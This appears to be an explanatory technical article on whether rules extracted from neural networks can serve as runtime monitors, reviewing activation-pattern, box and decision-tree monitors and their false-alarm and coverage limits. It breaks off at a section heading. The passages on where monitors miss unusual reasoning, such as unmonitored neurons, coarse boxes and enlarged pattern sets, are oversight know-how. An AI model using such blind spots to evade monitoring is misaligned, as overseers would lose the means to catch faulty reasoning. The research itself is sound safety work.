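# Can rules extracted from a neural network be used at runtime to flag departures from its usual reasoning?

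## Rule extraction, runtime monitors and what counts as a departure

Rule extraction means deriving readable if-then statements from a trained neural network. A runtime monitor checks a deployed model as it runs and flags individual inputs or outputs. Extracted rules can be used in a monitor if they describe how the network usually gets from an input to an output. The monitor then flags cases where the network does something the rules don't describe. Whether this works depends a good deal on how such a departure is defined.

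A neural network is a long calculation in layers. The first layer holds the input, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Every unit in the next layer (also called a neuron) multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant $b_i$, and puts the sum through a simple function σ:

$$y_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The number $y_i$ is the unit's activation. A popular choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a unit can be called "on" or "off". Each layer feeds the next, and a classifier picks the class with the largest number in the last layer. Training sets the weights automatically from examples, so engineers don't decide what a given unit is for.

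Inspecting a neural network's units one at a time explains little about how it reaches its decisions. Frosst and Hinton (2017) argue in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* that this is because a unit's contribution depends on all the other units in its layer, and because a network can reach reliable decisions by adding up a very large number of weak regularities. The usual response is to approximate the network with something simpler that a person can read, such as a rule set, a decision tree (a sequence of questions that ends in an answer), or a graph of which internal quantities feed into which.

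*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines a rule as a statement of the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), meaning that whenever the input x meets the condition φ, the network's output N(x) meets the condition ψ. An ideal rule set would always match the network's behavior, cover every input, contain only a few short rules, and come from an efficient algorithm. The first property is hard to check. Wurm proves that deciding whether given rules hold for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. One counterexample disproves a false rule, but with every known method for confirming true rules, the worst-case computation grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. Most rule sets therefore come with a measured rate of agreement with the network rather than a proof that they are correct.

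### Early rule extraction

Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since the late 1980s, according to *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026). Many early methods turned each unit into a rule and its incoming weights into the rule's conditions. That works if units stand for clear logical facts, but they typically don't.

*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1994) proposed a method that treats the network as a whole and proves the rules it extracts. To test a candidate rule such as "if the input lies in this box of values, the class is C", the method assumes that some input in the box gets a different class and writes this down as a range of permitted activations for each unit. It then tightens the ranges layer by layer, forwards and backwards, using linear programming (which finds the largest and smallest values that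 a set of linear constraints allows). If the ranges contradict each other, no such input exists and the rule holds without exception. If no contradiction turns up, the rule may be true or false, because the method handles the layers separately and can fail to prove true rules. To find candidates, Thrun started from a single example and enlarged the box around it a little at a time, proving the rule at each step.

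His test case was a small network that modelled a robot arm with five joints. The rules had to separate safe joint angles from those that would drive the arm into the table. One rule declared the arm safe if the second angle was at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, and this rule alone covered 17.1% of all configurations. After that the returns fell off fast. On average the first ten rules covered 30.2% of the space and the first thousand 61.6%. Ten thousand rules still left 15.6% uncovered, since box-shaped rules can only creep up on a curved boundary. Thrun doubted that compact, accurate rule sets exist for arbitrary networks at all. "Neural networks are their own best description," he wrote. (*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* avoids the difficulty with networks whose units, under certain conditions, spell out a logical formula exactly. That is no help to anyone who already has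 an ordinary network.)

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, describes TREPAN, a mid-1990s algorithm that produces short decision trees but does not prove that they match the network. Without looking inside the network, TREPAN generates inputs, has the network classify them, and grows a tree to reproduce its answers. Because it can generate as many inputs as it needs, it considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each split, even deep in the tree, where a conventional algorithm has little data left. It first expands the parts of the tree that many inputs reach and that agree poorly with the network. In the experiments, trees were limited to 15 internal nodes, and the average on each task was between 9 and 12.

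Craven and Shavlik scored their trees on accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the tree classifies correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the same output as the network, right or wrong. On heart-disease records, the tree had an accuracy of 81.8%, against 84.5% for the network, and a fidelity of 94.1%. Across four tasks, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. The two scores can differ widely. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a linear model that closely matched a network's predictions of medical insurance costs but predicted the actual costs poorly.

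Frosst and Hinton's 2017 soft decision tree is a later, related method. Each inner node computes a weighted sum of the pixels and turns it into a probability of branching right, and each leaf holds a fixed distribution over the classes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45% accuracy when it learned from the true labels, and 96.76% when it learned from a blend of the labels and a neural network's predictions. The network itself reached 99.21%. Frosst and Hinton write that the tree mimics the network's input-output function but "works in a completely different way".

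*NEUROLOGIC* (2025) describes two families of rule extraction methods: pedagogical methods, which learn only from the network's inputs and outputs, and decompositional methods, which use its weights and structure. TREPAN and the soft tree are pedagogical, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to monitor the network's process. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) similarly distinguishes external fidelity (same outputs) from internal fidelity (same decision process), and notes that the first doesn't guarantee the second. One way to test for internal fidelity is to intervene on the network. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns networks that make predictions from tables of data, does this by overwriting parts of a model's internals. The aim is to reject rules that match the model's outputs but don't describe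 the computation that produces them.

### Explaining, replacing and watching

Rule extraction was originally meant for explanation. An analyst reads the tree and learns what the network relies on. Other people extract rules to replace the network. Frosst and Hinton proposed running the tree in the network's place where an explanation is essential, and accepting the loss of accuracy.

In a recent example from computer security, *Ano2Rule*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, replaces detectors trained on normal network traffic with rules describing the traffic they accept. (Li, Li and colleagues published a first version in 2023 as *Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction*.) Traffic that matches no rule counts as an attack. One set of conditions for normal traffic requires a mean packet size above 101.68, a mean gap between packets above 0.063 and a connection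 longer than 12.61. A denial-of-service flood, which sends tiny packets in quick succession, fails all three. Li and colleagues write that fidelity exceeded 0.95 on every dataset, but their table, which covers four detectors on four datasets, shows values from 0.888 to 1.00. Each check takes microseconds. However, the rules classify traffic and can't be used to monitor the detector's reasoning, because the detector no longer runs.

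Extracted rules can serve a third purpose besides explaining a network or replacing it, which is monitoring it. The network still gives the answers, and the rules only decide when to raise an alarm. The rules therefore have to hold up on unusual inputs, where an alarm would matter most, a requirement that explanation and replacement can partly do without. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that most simplified stand-ins for a model have to agree with it only on a finite set of examples. Exact agreement on every input is possible for some kinds of model, but it takes a lot of computation. A fidelity of 95% on ordinary test data doesn't measure how well the rules match the network on kinds of input missing from that data.

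### Three kinds of alarm

A simple example is a network with two hidden neurons (units between input and output) that sorts inputs into class A and class B. It subtracts neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's, subtracts another 1, and outputs A if the result is above zero. A neuron is on when its activation is above zero. The engineers collect reference data, which are inputs they assume to be normal and use to define what is usual for the monitor. In this example, every reference input belongs to class A, and on each of them neuron 1 was on and neuron 2 was off. The engineers therefore write the rule that neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off implies class A. The network then receives three new inputs.

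| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score | Network's output | Rule's prediction | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0 | 2.0 | A | A | none |
| 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | A | no rule matches | coverage |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | B | A | disagreement |

The first input raises no alarm. On the second, both neurons are on and no rule matches, so the monitor raises a coverage alarm. The output alone would not reveal this change, because the class and score are the same as for the first input. On the third, neuron 1 is barely on. The rule applies and predicts A, but the network outputs B, so the monitor raises a disagreement alarm.

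Now suppose the engineers had instead collected inputs on which the network misbehaved, and found the same rule because neuron 1 was on and neuron 2 was off in all of them. The rule then describes a fault, and the alarm goes off when an input matches it. This kind of known-fault alarm requires examples, or at least a description, of the bad behaviour in advance, so it offers little protection against a fault that nobody anticipated.

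All three alarms can go off on normal inputs. The one-rule monitor would raise a coverage alarm on every ordinary member of class B, because no rule describes them. The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases on which a monitor raises an alarm, and for disagreement alarms it follows directly from fidelity. TREPAN's trees disagreed with their networks on between 4.1% and 14.3% of ordinary test cases, so disagreement monitors built from those trees would have had false alarm rates in that range. On a million normal inputs a day, even the lowest rate would produce 41,000 false alarms. A disagreement monitor built from a pedagogical tree also misses cases where the network reaches its usual answer by an unusual route, as with the second input in the table, because the tree still agrees with the network.

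Many monitors produce a graded score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. Researchers often avoid that choice by reporting the AUROC, the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, it doesn't show how many false alarms a particular threshold would cause.

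### What counts as a departure

A departure occurs when the network reaches its output by an internal process not seen in the reference data. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has proposed nearly the same thing: flagging outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. The second input in the table is a departure, since no reference input had both neurons on. The third is debatable, because its on/off pattern is not new but something about its actual numbers is. Whether two processes count as the same depends on how finely they are described. Anyone building a monitor has to choose a level of detail, usually by choosing what the monitor records.

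A departure from the network's usual reasoning is different from an unusual input or a wrong answer. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows a picture of a cat that the network labelled correctly, although it had been brightened so heavily that the network's accuracy on pictures altered to that degree fell from 93.7% to 37.9%. It also shows an unaltered picture of a frog that the network got wrong. Neither case need involve a departure. The cat picture may have activated the same features as other cat pictures, and the frog picture may have activated the features that the network usually uses to recognise some other class.

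Harm is also distinct from unfamiliar questions, wrong answers and departures. A language model that gives a burglar correct instructions for opening a lock has done harm, but the question may be of a familiar kind and the model may have produced the answer just as it produces any other set of instructions. A departure can also occur when the question is familiar and the answer is correct and harmless. Suppose a language model works out sums step by step throughout the reference data, then answers a similar sum correctly by retrieving a memorised answer. The reason to flag this answer is that tests on the reference data never exercised the retrieval process, so there is no evidence that it will keep giving correct answers.

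Experimenters have no labels for departures from a network's usual reasoning. They can easily tell that an image comes from a different dataset or that an answer is wrong, and can fairly easily have people mark an answer as harmful. But to tell that a network reached its answer in a new way, they would need an understanding of its internals that they don't have. Most experiments therefore measure novelty, error or harm as a substitute, and readers need to know which one was measured to interpret the result.

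Novelty and error are also poor substitutes for each other. Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 27 sets of altered or foreign images, using two network designs. They found that very good scores for spotting novelty could give a false impression of safety and did not identify the monitor that caught errors best. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) criticise the literature for blurring novelty and error. They sort monitors by whether they check the operating conditions, the input's similarity to the training data, or the model's behaviour. The last category is somewhat unclear, because they describe it as detecting anomalous behaviour from internal states or outputs but evaluate it by whether the model errs.

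*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the related criticism that detectors using a network's internal features measure whether those features are atypical, when the user wants to know whether the input is novel. Atypical features are much closer to what someone looking for departures wants to detect. Even when novelty is the agreed target, the labels can mislead. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that labelled a class as novel although the model had trained on it. The AUROC was 0.326, worse than guessing, and rose to 0.911 under a protocol that removed the mistake.

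Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, come closest to defining a departure directly. Their network locates the corners of a runway in a camera image. They break its activations down into 512 recurring patterns and identify the ones that respond to runway structure and contribute most to the prediction. If those patterns are absent, the monitor should discard the prediction, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident. They call this out-of-model-scope detection, a term Guérin and colleagues had already used for detecting plain errors. For the experiment, they labelled ordinary images as one class and crops with all four runway corners outside the frame as the other. With about 34 of the 512 patterns, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96. That figure measures how well the monitor, which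 was trained on examples of both classes, can tell whether an image contains a runway.

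## Monitors that store the activation patterns seen in training

One rule was enough to describe the usual behaviour of a network with two hidden neurons, but layers in real networks have dozens to thousands of neurons, so engineers need to collect the rules automatically. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, did this by storing every combination of on and off neurons that the training data produced in one layer. If a new input produces a combination that wasn't stored, the monitor raises a coverage alarm. Their intended application was automated driving, and their example is a scooter that a network labels as a car.

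The monitor doesn't require any changes to the network. Engineers pass the training images through the finished network once more and record one layer near the output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features. For each image they write 1 for every neuron that is on and 0 for every neuron that is off, which gives a binary word. Each class has its own set of words, and a word enters the set only if the network classified the image correctly:

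$$Z_c^0=\{\,\mathrm{pat}(x)\;:\;x\in T_c,\ \mathrm{dec}(x)=c\,\}$$

Here $T_c$ contains the training images of class c, dec(x) is the class the network picks for image x, and pat(x) is the image's word.

Many normal inputs produce a word that differs slightly from all the stored ones, so Cheng and colleagues enlarge the set. The Hamming distance between two words is the number of positions in which they differ. The enlarged set $Z_c^\gamma$ contains every word within Hamming distance γ of a word in $Z_c^0$. When the network assigns a new input to class c, the monitor looks up the input's word in $Z_c^\gamma$ and warns if it isn't there.

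### A five-neuron example

Suppose the monitored layer has five neurons, and the training data contain three photos of stop signs (A to C), all of which the network classifies correctly. The network then labels three new photos (D to F) as stop signs.

| Photo | Activations | Word | Distance to nearest stored word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 2.1, 0, 0.7, 0, 1.3 | 10101 | stored |
| B (training) | 1.8, 0, 0.2, 0, 0.9 | 10101 | stored |
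| C (training) | 2.4, 0, 0, 0, 1.1 | 10001 | stored |
| D (new) | 1.9, 0, 0.4, 0.6, 1.2 | 10111 | 1 |
| E (new) | 0, 1.5, 0, 0.8, 0.9 | 01011 | 3 |
| F (new) | 40, 0, 0.01, 0, 0.02 | 10101 | 0 |

The set for stop signs holds two words, 10101 and 10001. The software stores it as a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one bit at a time and merges branches that lead to the same answer. This diagram checks that neurons 1 and 5 are on and neurons 2 and 4 are off. It skips neuron 3, which was on for some training photos and off for others. The diagram is therefore a readable rule for which activation patterns count as familiar for a stop sign.

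With γ = 0, photos D and E cause warnings. To enlarge the set by one step, the software drops the question about one neuron at a time and merges the results. The first step enlarges the set from 2 to 10 of the 32 possible words, which lets D pass. The second step brings it to 22 and the third to 30, which lets E pass too. After the fourth step, the set contains all 32 words and the monitor can never warn. Photo F passes at every setting, although neuron 1 is more than sixteen times as active as in any training photo and neuron 5 is barely active.

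Looking up a word is fast because the time grows only in proportion to the number of monitored neurons. Building the diagram is harder, and Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 variables, one per neuron. For larger layers, they monitor only the neurons with a strong influence on the class in question, measured by the derivative of the class's output with respect to the neuron's activation. In the last hidden layer, this derivative is usually just the weight connecting the neuron to the class's output. Activity in the other neurons can't cause an alarm, so the monitor can miss departures that affect the classification. For example, a neuron with almost no weight for "stop sign" can have a large negative weight for a rival class, and unusual activity there could make "stop sign" win by lowering the rival's score.

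### What enlarging the set costs

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on MNIST digits, watching a layer of 40 neurons, and on German traffic signs. For the traffic signs, they built a monitor only for the stop sign and watched a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer.

| Test | γ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that the network misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
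| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

As γ grows, alarms become rarer and a larger share of them coincide with errors. The table doesn't give the number of errors the monitor missed, but it can be calculated for the digits. The network misclassified 1.19% of MNIST's 10,000 test images, or 119. With γ = 0, the monitor flagged 766 images and caught 82 of the 119 errors. With γ = 2, it flagged 60 and caught 19. Raising γ from 0 to 2 therefore cut false alarms from 684 to 41 but increased missed errors from 37 to 100.

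The results for stop signs look better. The percentages are consistent with a sample of just 240 images. If that was the sample size, the number of flagged images fell from 79 to 11 while the number of errors among them fell only from eight to six, which is too few errors to rely on.

With 40 neurons and γ = 2, the monitor accepts 820 other words for each one it stores, and nobody has checked how the network behaves on any of them. Some belong to normal images that were not in the training data, so accepting them reduces false alarms, but others belong to images that the monitor should have flagged. Cheng and colleagues suggest raising γ on a validation set until an alarm is likely to mean a misclassification. This is sensible if the aim is to find errors, but it also discards any alarm about an unusual process that led to the right answer.

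### Ranges in place of bits

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, keep the general plan but store ranges of activations. For each class, they collect the activations from correctly classified training images, group similar ones into clusters, and record each neuron's lowest and highest values in each cluster, which form a box with one dimension per neuron. At runtime, the monitor accepts an input if its activations lie inside any box for the predicted class. In a small example, the training inputs of one class give values from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second, so an input with a first activation of 0.1 would cause an alarm.

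A box needs only two numbers per neuron, regardless of the amount of training data. When Henzinger and colleagues tried the on-off monitor on a layer of 84 neurons, it ran out of memory (8 GB), although it was supposed to handle up to 200. On MNIST, their own monitor took 2 seconds to check 10,000 images while covering four layers, and the on-off monitor took 17 seconds while covering one.

To test novelty detection, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in four image collections and used the remaining classes as novelties. The standard alternative, raising an alarm whenever the network's confidence fell below 0.9 or 0.99, worked poorly when the network had been trained on few classes, because networks often assign high confidence to inputs from unfamiliar classes. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) report in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens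 of Formal Methods)* that a network trained on digits classified about 4,000 of 10,000 pictures of clothing as digits with a confidence above 0.95. The boxes don't depend on that confidence. Monitoring several layers together mostly added correct alarms. When Henzinger and colleagues also used the test images of known classes to build the boxes, the false alarms disappeared and the detection of novelties often barely changed, so the false alarms came from a shortage of reference data.

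Henzinger and colleagues also prove that once no further input from a known class could widen the boxes, any input that raises an alarm doesn't belong to the predicted class. Nobody can confirm that a real monitor has reached this point. The proof also doesn't cover inputs that fall inside a box, and for these they suggest running a second detector in parallel.

The inside of a box can be mostly empty. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, illustrate this with five points in two dimensions. If the points are split into two clusters with a box each, the two boxes together cover an eighth of the area of a single box around all five. The paper also tests 480 monitors for a digit network on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. False alarms were rare, but the monitors missed a great many clothing pictures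 because the boxes were too coarse. Shrinking the boxes always caught more of them, and in most cases false alarms increased only once the clusters had become very small, so the original boxes had been larger than necessary. In the extreme case, each cluster contains one training image and the monitor rejects practically everything new.

Wu and colleagues also built boxes from misclassified training images, so the monitor can flag inputs whose activations resemble those of known errors. If an input falls inside both kinds of box, the monitor returns "uncertain". They also point out that Henzinger and colleagues counted misclassified images from known classes as detected novelties, so the earlier results mix novelty with error.

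### A guarantee against some false alarms

In a laboratory test on a race track, small changes in lighting set off too many alarms. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) addresses this by adding a margin to the stored set. For each training image, the method calculates bounds on each monitored neuron's activation if every pixel changed by up to Δ. It can also apply the changes at a later layer instead. The bounds include every activation these changes could produce, though they may be wider than necessary. A range monitor widens its ranges to include the bounds. An on-off monitor marks a neuron as "don't care" if the bounds allow it to be either on or off, which stores both possibilities.

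The guarantee is that if the monitor raises an alarm on an input x, no training input t satisfies

$$|x_j-t_j|\le\Delta\quad\text{for every pixel } j$$

The guarantee means only that an input this close to a training image never causes an alarm. A monitor that never raised any alarm would also satisfy it, and Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever gave warnings. The guarantee can even make the monitor miss errors. If a change smaller than Δ to a training image made the network give a wrong answer, the monitor would be certain not to raise an alarm.

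On the track, the margin cut the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. Cheng writes that the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but gives no detection rates. At ten pictures a second, the lower rate still means a false alarm every 80 seconds on average.

### Later versions

Binary decision diagrams proved impractical for large networks. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) returned to on-off patterns without them in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*. Their monitor stores all the training patterns in a list, uses a graphics processor to find the one nearest to the new pattern, and treats the Hamming distance between the two as a graded score. They also extended the method to convolutional layers, which apply the same filters all over an image, by converting only the strongest response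 of each filter into a bit. Averaged over 308 combinations of image collections, the AUROC for novelty was 0.914 with one network design and 0.857 with another, slightly higher than with any other method they tried. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it was only 0.77 and 0.66. They chose the thresholds and layers using novel images from a separate collection, so the monitor no longer learned from normal data alone.

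Boxes are also used in formal verification, as the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues explains. A verifier first proves that no activations inside the box can lead to a dangerous output, and the monitor then checks that each input's activations stay inside the box. The proof only has to cover the network's last layers. The tutorial also describes monitors that tolerate a few out-of-range neurons before warning. It concludes that the field still lacks a rigorous way to design and validate such detectors.

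*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent version. It replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score that counts how many monitored values lie outside the best-fitting box. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a version that weights the count by the network's class probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.95 for images very different from the training data, such as textures, and 0.79 for images that resemble it. These results are competitive, though SCALE, a method that adjusts activations, did better on both.

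There may be no single best monitor. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) compared a large library of monitors on a digit-recognition network, and none did well on every kind of novelty. One had the highest AUROC for images with added noise (0.89) but an AUROC of 0 for images with inverted colours, so it ranked the inverted images as more normal than the originals.

### From an unseen pattern to unusual reasoning

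Henzinger and colleagues take an alarm to mean that the network processed the input "in an unusual way". For on-off patterns, there is a good mathematical argument for this. With a given set of ReLU units on, every unit either passes on its weighted sum or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that the on-off patterns therefore divide all possible inputs into regions, with a single formula in each. An input with a new pattern lies in a region that contains no training images.

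But the argument is about the activation pattern of the entire network, and the 2018 monitor records only one layer or part of one. Two inputs can have the same word in that layer and different patterns in all the layers before it. A new word can also result from a trivial change. The formulas of neighbouring regions agree where they meet, so when a unit's weighted sum rises from just below zero to just above it, a bit flips but the output hardly changes. Many of the 684 correctly classified digits that the strictest monitor flagged were probably like this. Others may have been real departures that happened to end in the right answer. The experiment can't distinguish the two because its only labels were for errors.

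Rounding also hides departures. Photo F in the five-neuron example has a familiar word but very unfamiliar activations, and a box would have caught it. But boxes don't record which activations occurred together. If neuron 1 was high only in one half of the reference data and neuron 2 only in the other, a single box accepts an input on which both are high, although that combination never occurred. Clustering helps only if it puts the two halves in separate boxes.

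The threshold above which a response is rounded to 1 also matters a lot. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, varied it in a network trained on pictures of clothing. With the threshold at the 30th percentile, one layer's patterns separated digits from clothing with 83% accuracy and random noise from clothing with 67%. At the 90th percentile, the figures were 64% and 79%. Changing which layers are monitored can also improve detection of one kind of departure and worsen detection of another. When Yahiaoui and colleagues added three earlier convolutional layers to the monitor of a CIFAR-100 network, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.90 for very different images but fell from 0.80 to 0.77 for similar ones. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of departure to expect therefore has no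 principled way to choose the threshold or the layers.

Finally, Hamming distance treats all neurons alike. In the stop-sign example, neuron 1 was on in every training photo, yet enlarging the stored set by a Hamming distance of one admits patterns in which it is off, just as it admits patterns in which an unimportant neuron has changed. A better monitor would learn which neurons matter for each class, as decision-tree rules over neurons do.

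## Decision-tree rules over neurons: the Prophecy tool

Prophecy learns from data which neurons matter for a given outcome. It fits a decision tree to the activations in one layer and turns the tree's branches into rules. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method, and *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) developed it into finished software. Each rule mentions only the neurons that the tree used, whereas a stored activation pattern specifies the state of every monitored neuron. Most of the published example rules have fifteen conditions or fewer.

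### From activations to rules

A Prophecy rule has the form

$$\forall x:\ \sigma(F_l(x))\Rightarrow P(F(x))$$

For an input x, $F_l(x)$ is the list of activations at layer l and F(x) is the network's output. The engineer chooses a property P, such as "the output is class 5". Prophecy finds σ, a list of conditions on individual neurons that must all hold. In the 2019 version, a condition could only require a neuron to be on or off. Later versions can use any threshold.

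To find σ, Prophecy runs the network on a set of inputs, records the activations at the chosen layer, and labels each input according to P. The label can be the predicted class, whether the prediction was correct, or anything else the engineer supplies. A standard algorithm then builds the decision tree. It finds the neuron and threshold that best separate the labels, splits the inputs into two groups, and repeats the process within each group. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a candidate rule, and the splits along the path are its conditions. Prophecy keeps a candidate only if its leaf is pure, meaning all training inputs that reach it have the same label. The number of those inputs is the rule's support.

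In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues illustrated this with a network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The two neurons in its first hidden layer compute $a=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$. The rest of the network amounts to the score

$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5a-0.2b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1b-0.5a)$$

and the output is class 1 if s is positive and class 2 if it is negative. They used five training inputs.

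| Input | Neuron 1 (a) | Neuron 2 (b) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | class 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | class 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | class 1 |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 7 | class 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | class 2 |

Two inputs have neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, and both belong to class 1, so that leaf is pure. Two others have both neurons on but belong to different classes, so Prophecy discards that leaf. The remaining rule for class 1 is "neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off". It holds for every input, because when b = 0 and a is above zero, the score, 0.5a, is positive.

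A rule from a pure leaf can still be false. If the tree could use the actual activations, it might produce the rule "if a > 0.5 and b ≤ 4, then class 1". Three training inputs support this rule and none contradicts it. But the input (2.1, 1.5), with a = 0.6 and b = 3.6, meets both conditions and has a score of −0.06, so the network outputs class 2. Prophecy therefore tests its rules on held-out data and can try to prove them.

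### Rules for handwritten digits

The 2025 paper demonstrates the tool on a small network that classifies MNIST digits and whose last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons. In the table, precision is the share of test images matching the rule for which its prediction was right. Recall is the share of all test images of the relevant kind that matched the rule.

| What the rule predicts | Layer | Conditions | Support | Test precision | Test recall |
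|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correctly recognised 2 | 32 neurons | 15 (on/off) | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| A correctly recognised 5 | 10 neurons | 12 (thresholds) | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% |
| A wrong answer | 32 neurons | 7 (thresholds) | 54 | 80% | 30% |

The rule for 5 explains very little, although it looks by far the best. The ten-neuron layer is the network's last and holds one score per digit. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and caps the scores for every other digit except 9 at values below 1,800. Any input that meets those conditions must therefore score higher for 5 than for those eight digits, and the only other possible answer is 9, whose score is capped at 2,664. Gopinath and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a layer too close to the output can give an uninteresting rule that covers every way of reaching the answer. Detecting unusual reasoning therefore requires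 rules from earlier layers. The rule for 2 comes from one layer earlier, but it matches fewer than a fifth of the correctly recognised 2s and was wrong on about one in nineteen of the test images it matched.

Low recall matters if the rules are used to raise coverage alarms. A monitor with only the rule for 5 would raise an alarm on 22% of correctly recognised 5s. Adding rules would reduce that share, but each additional rule tends to have less support and so less evidence behind it.

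Other researchers have applied the same procedure to features of the input, such as whether a particular object is in the picture. Under one rule in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026), a feature is present if one neuron's value is at most 4.32 and another's is at most 1.94. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, repeated earlier experiments with such rules and found higher precision than the original work had. The choice of network, training and features barely affected precision but greatly affected recall, so an engineer can't assume that rules which cover most normal inputs in one network will do so in another.

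### What a proof covers

For proofs, Prophecy uses Marabou, a program that determines whether a neural network has any input that meets a given set of constraints. Prophecy takes the best-supported rule for class c and collects the training images that match it. It records the lowest and highest value of each pixel and of each neuron in the layer, which gives one box in the space of images and another in the space of activations. For each rival class c′, Marabou then searches for an input x with

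$$X_{\min}\le x\le X_{\max},\qquad V_{\min}\le F_l(x)\le V_{\max},\qquad F(x)_{c'}>F(x)_c$$

where X and V are the limits of the two boxes and $F(x)_c$ is the score of class c. If no such input exists for any rival class, the network outputs c everywhere in the region.

Marabou proved the rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. After 20 minutes, its proof of the rule for 2 was still incomplete. It had shown that the network never classifies an image in the region as a 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

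When a proof attempt fails, Prophecy shrinks the region. It first fixes the layer's activations to those of a single matching image and, if that isn't enough, fixes the pixels as well. The last attempt always succeeds, because it covers one image whose output is already known. A "proved" result therefore means little unless the size of the region is also reported.

Even with a proof over the full region, a new image can satisfy every condition of the rule and still lie outside the boxes, for instance because one pixel is brighter than in any matching training image. Unusual images are especially likely to fall outside them, so the guarantee tends not to cover the images for which a monitor would be most useful.

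The proof also covers only what the network outputs, not whether that output is correct. Marabou can prove that the network will output 5, but not that the picture shows a 5. In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues wanted to prove that a network's predictions of the noise made by an aircraft wing section were within 0.192 of the true value, but nobody knows the true value for unmeasured inputs. Instead, they checked that the predictions stayed within the range of outputs seen in training, widened by 0.192 at each end. For the same reason, nobody can prove that a rule predicting when the network will be wrong holds over a region of new inputs.

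If Marabou has proved a rule for a region of inputs, a monitor that flags disagreement between the rule and the network will never raise an alarm inside that region. The proof is still useful if the monitor only checks whether each input lies inside the region, as with the verified boxes in the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues.

In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues used rules in a similar way on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. A single rule at the fifth layer matched 109,417 of 384,221 inputs, all of which led to the advice "clear of conflict". They wanted to prove that the network gives this advice whenever the other aircraft is within a certain range of distances, angles and speeds. Proving this directly took about 31 minutes, but it took only 7 minutes to prove first that all inputs in that range match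 the rule and then that the rule implies the advice. To make the second step work, however, they had to tighten the rule until it fixed the state of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, which made it hardly different from a stored activation pattern.

### Predicting errors at runtime

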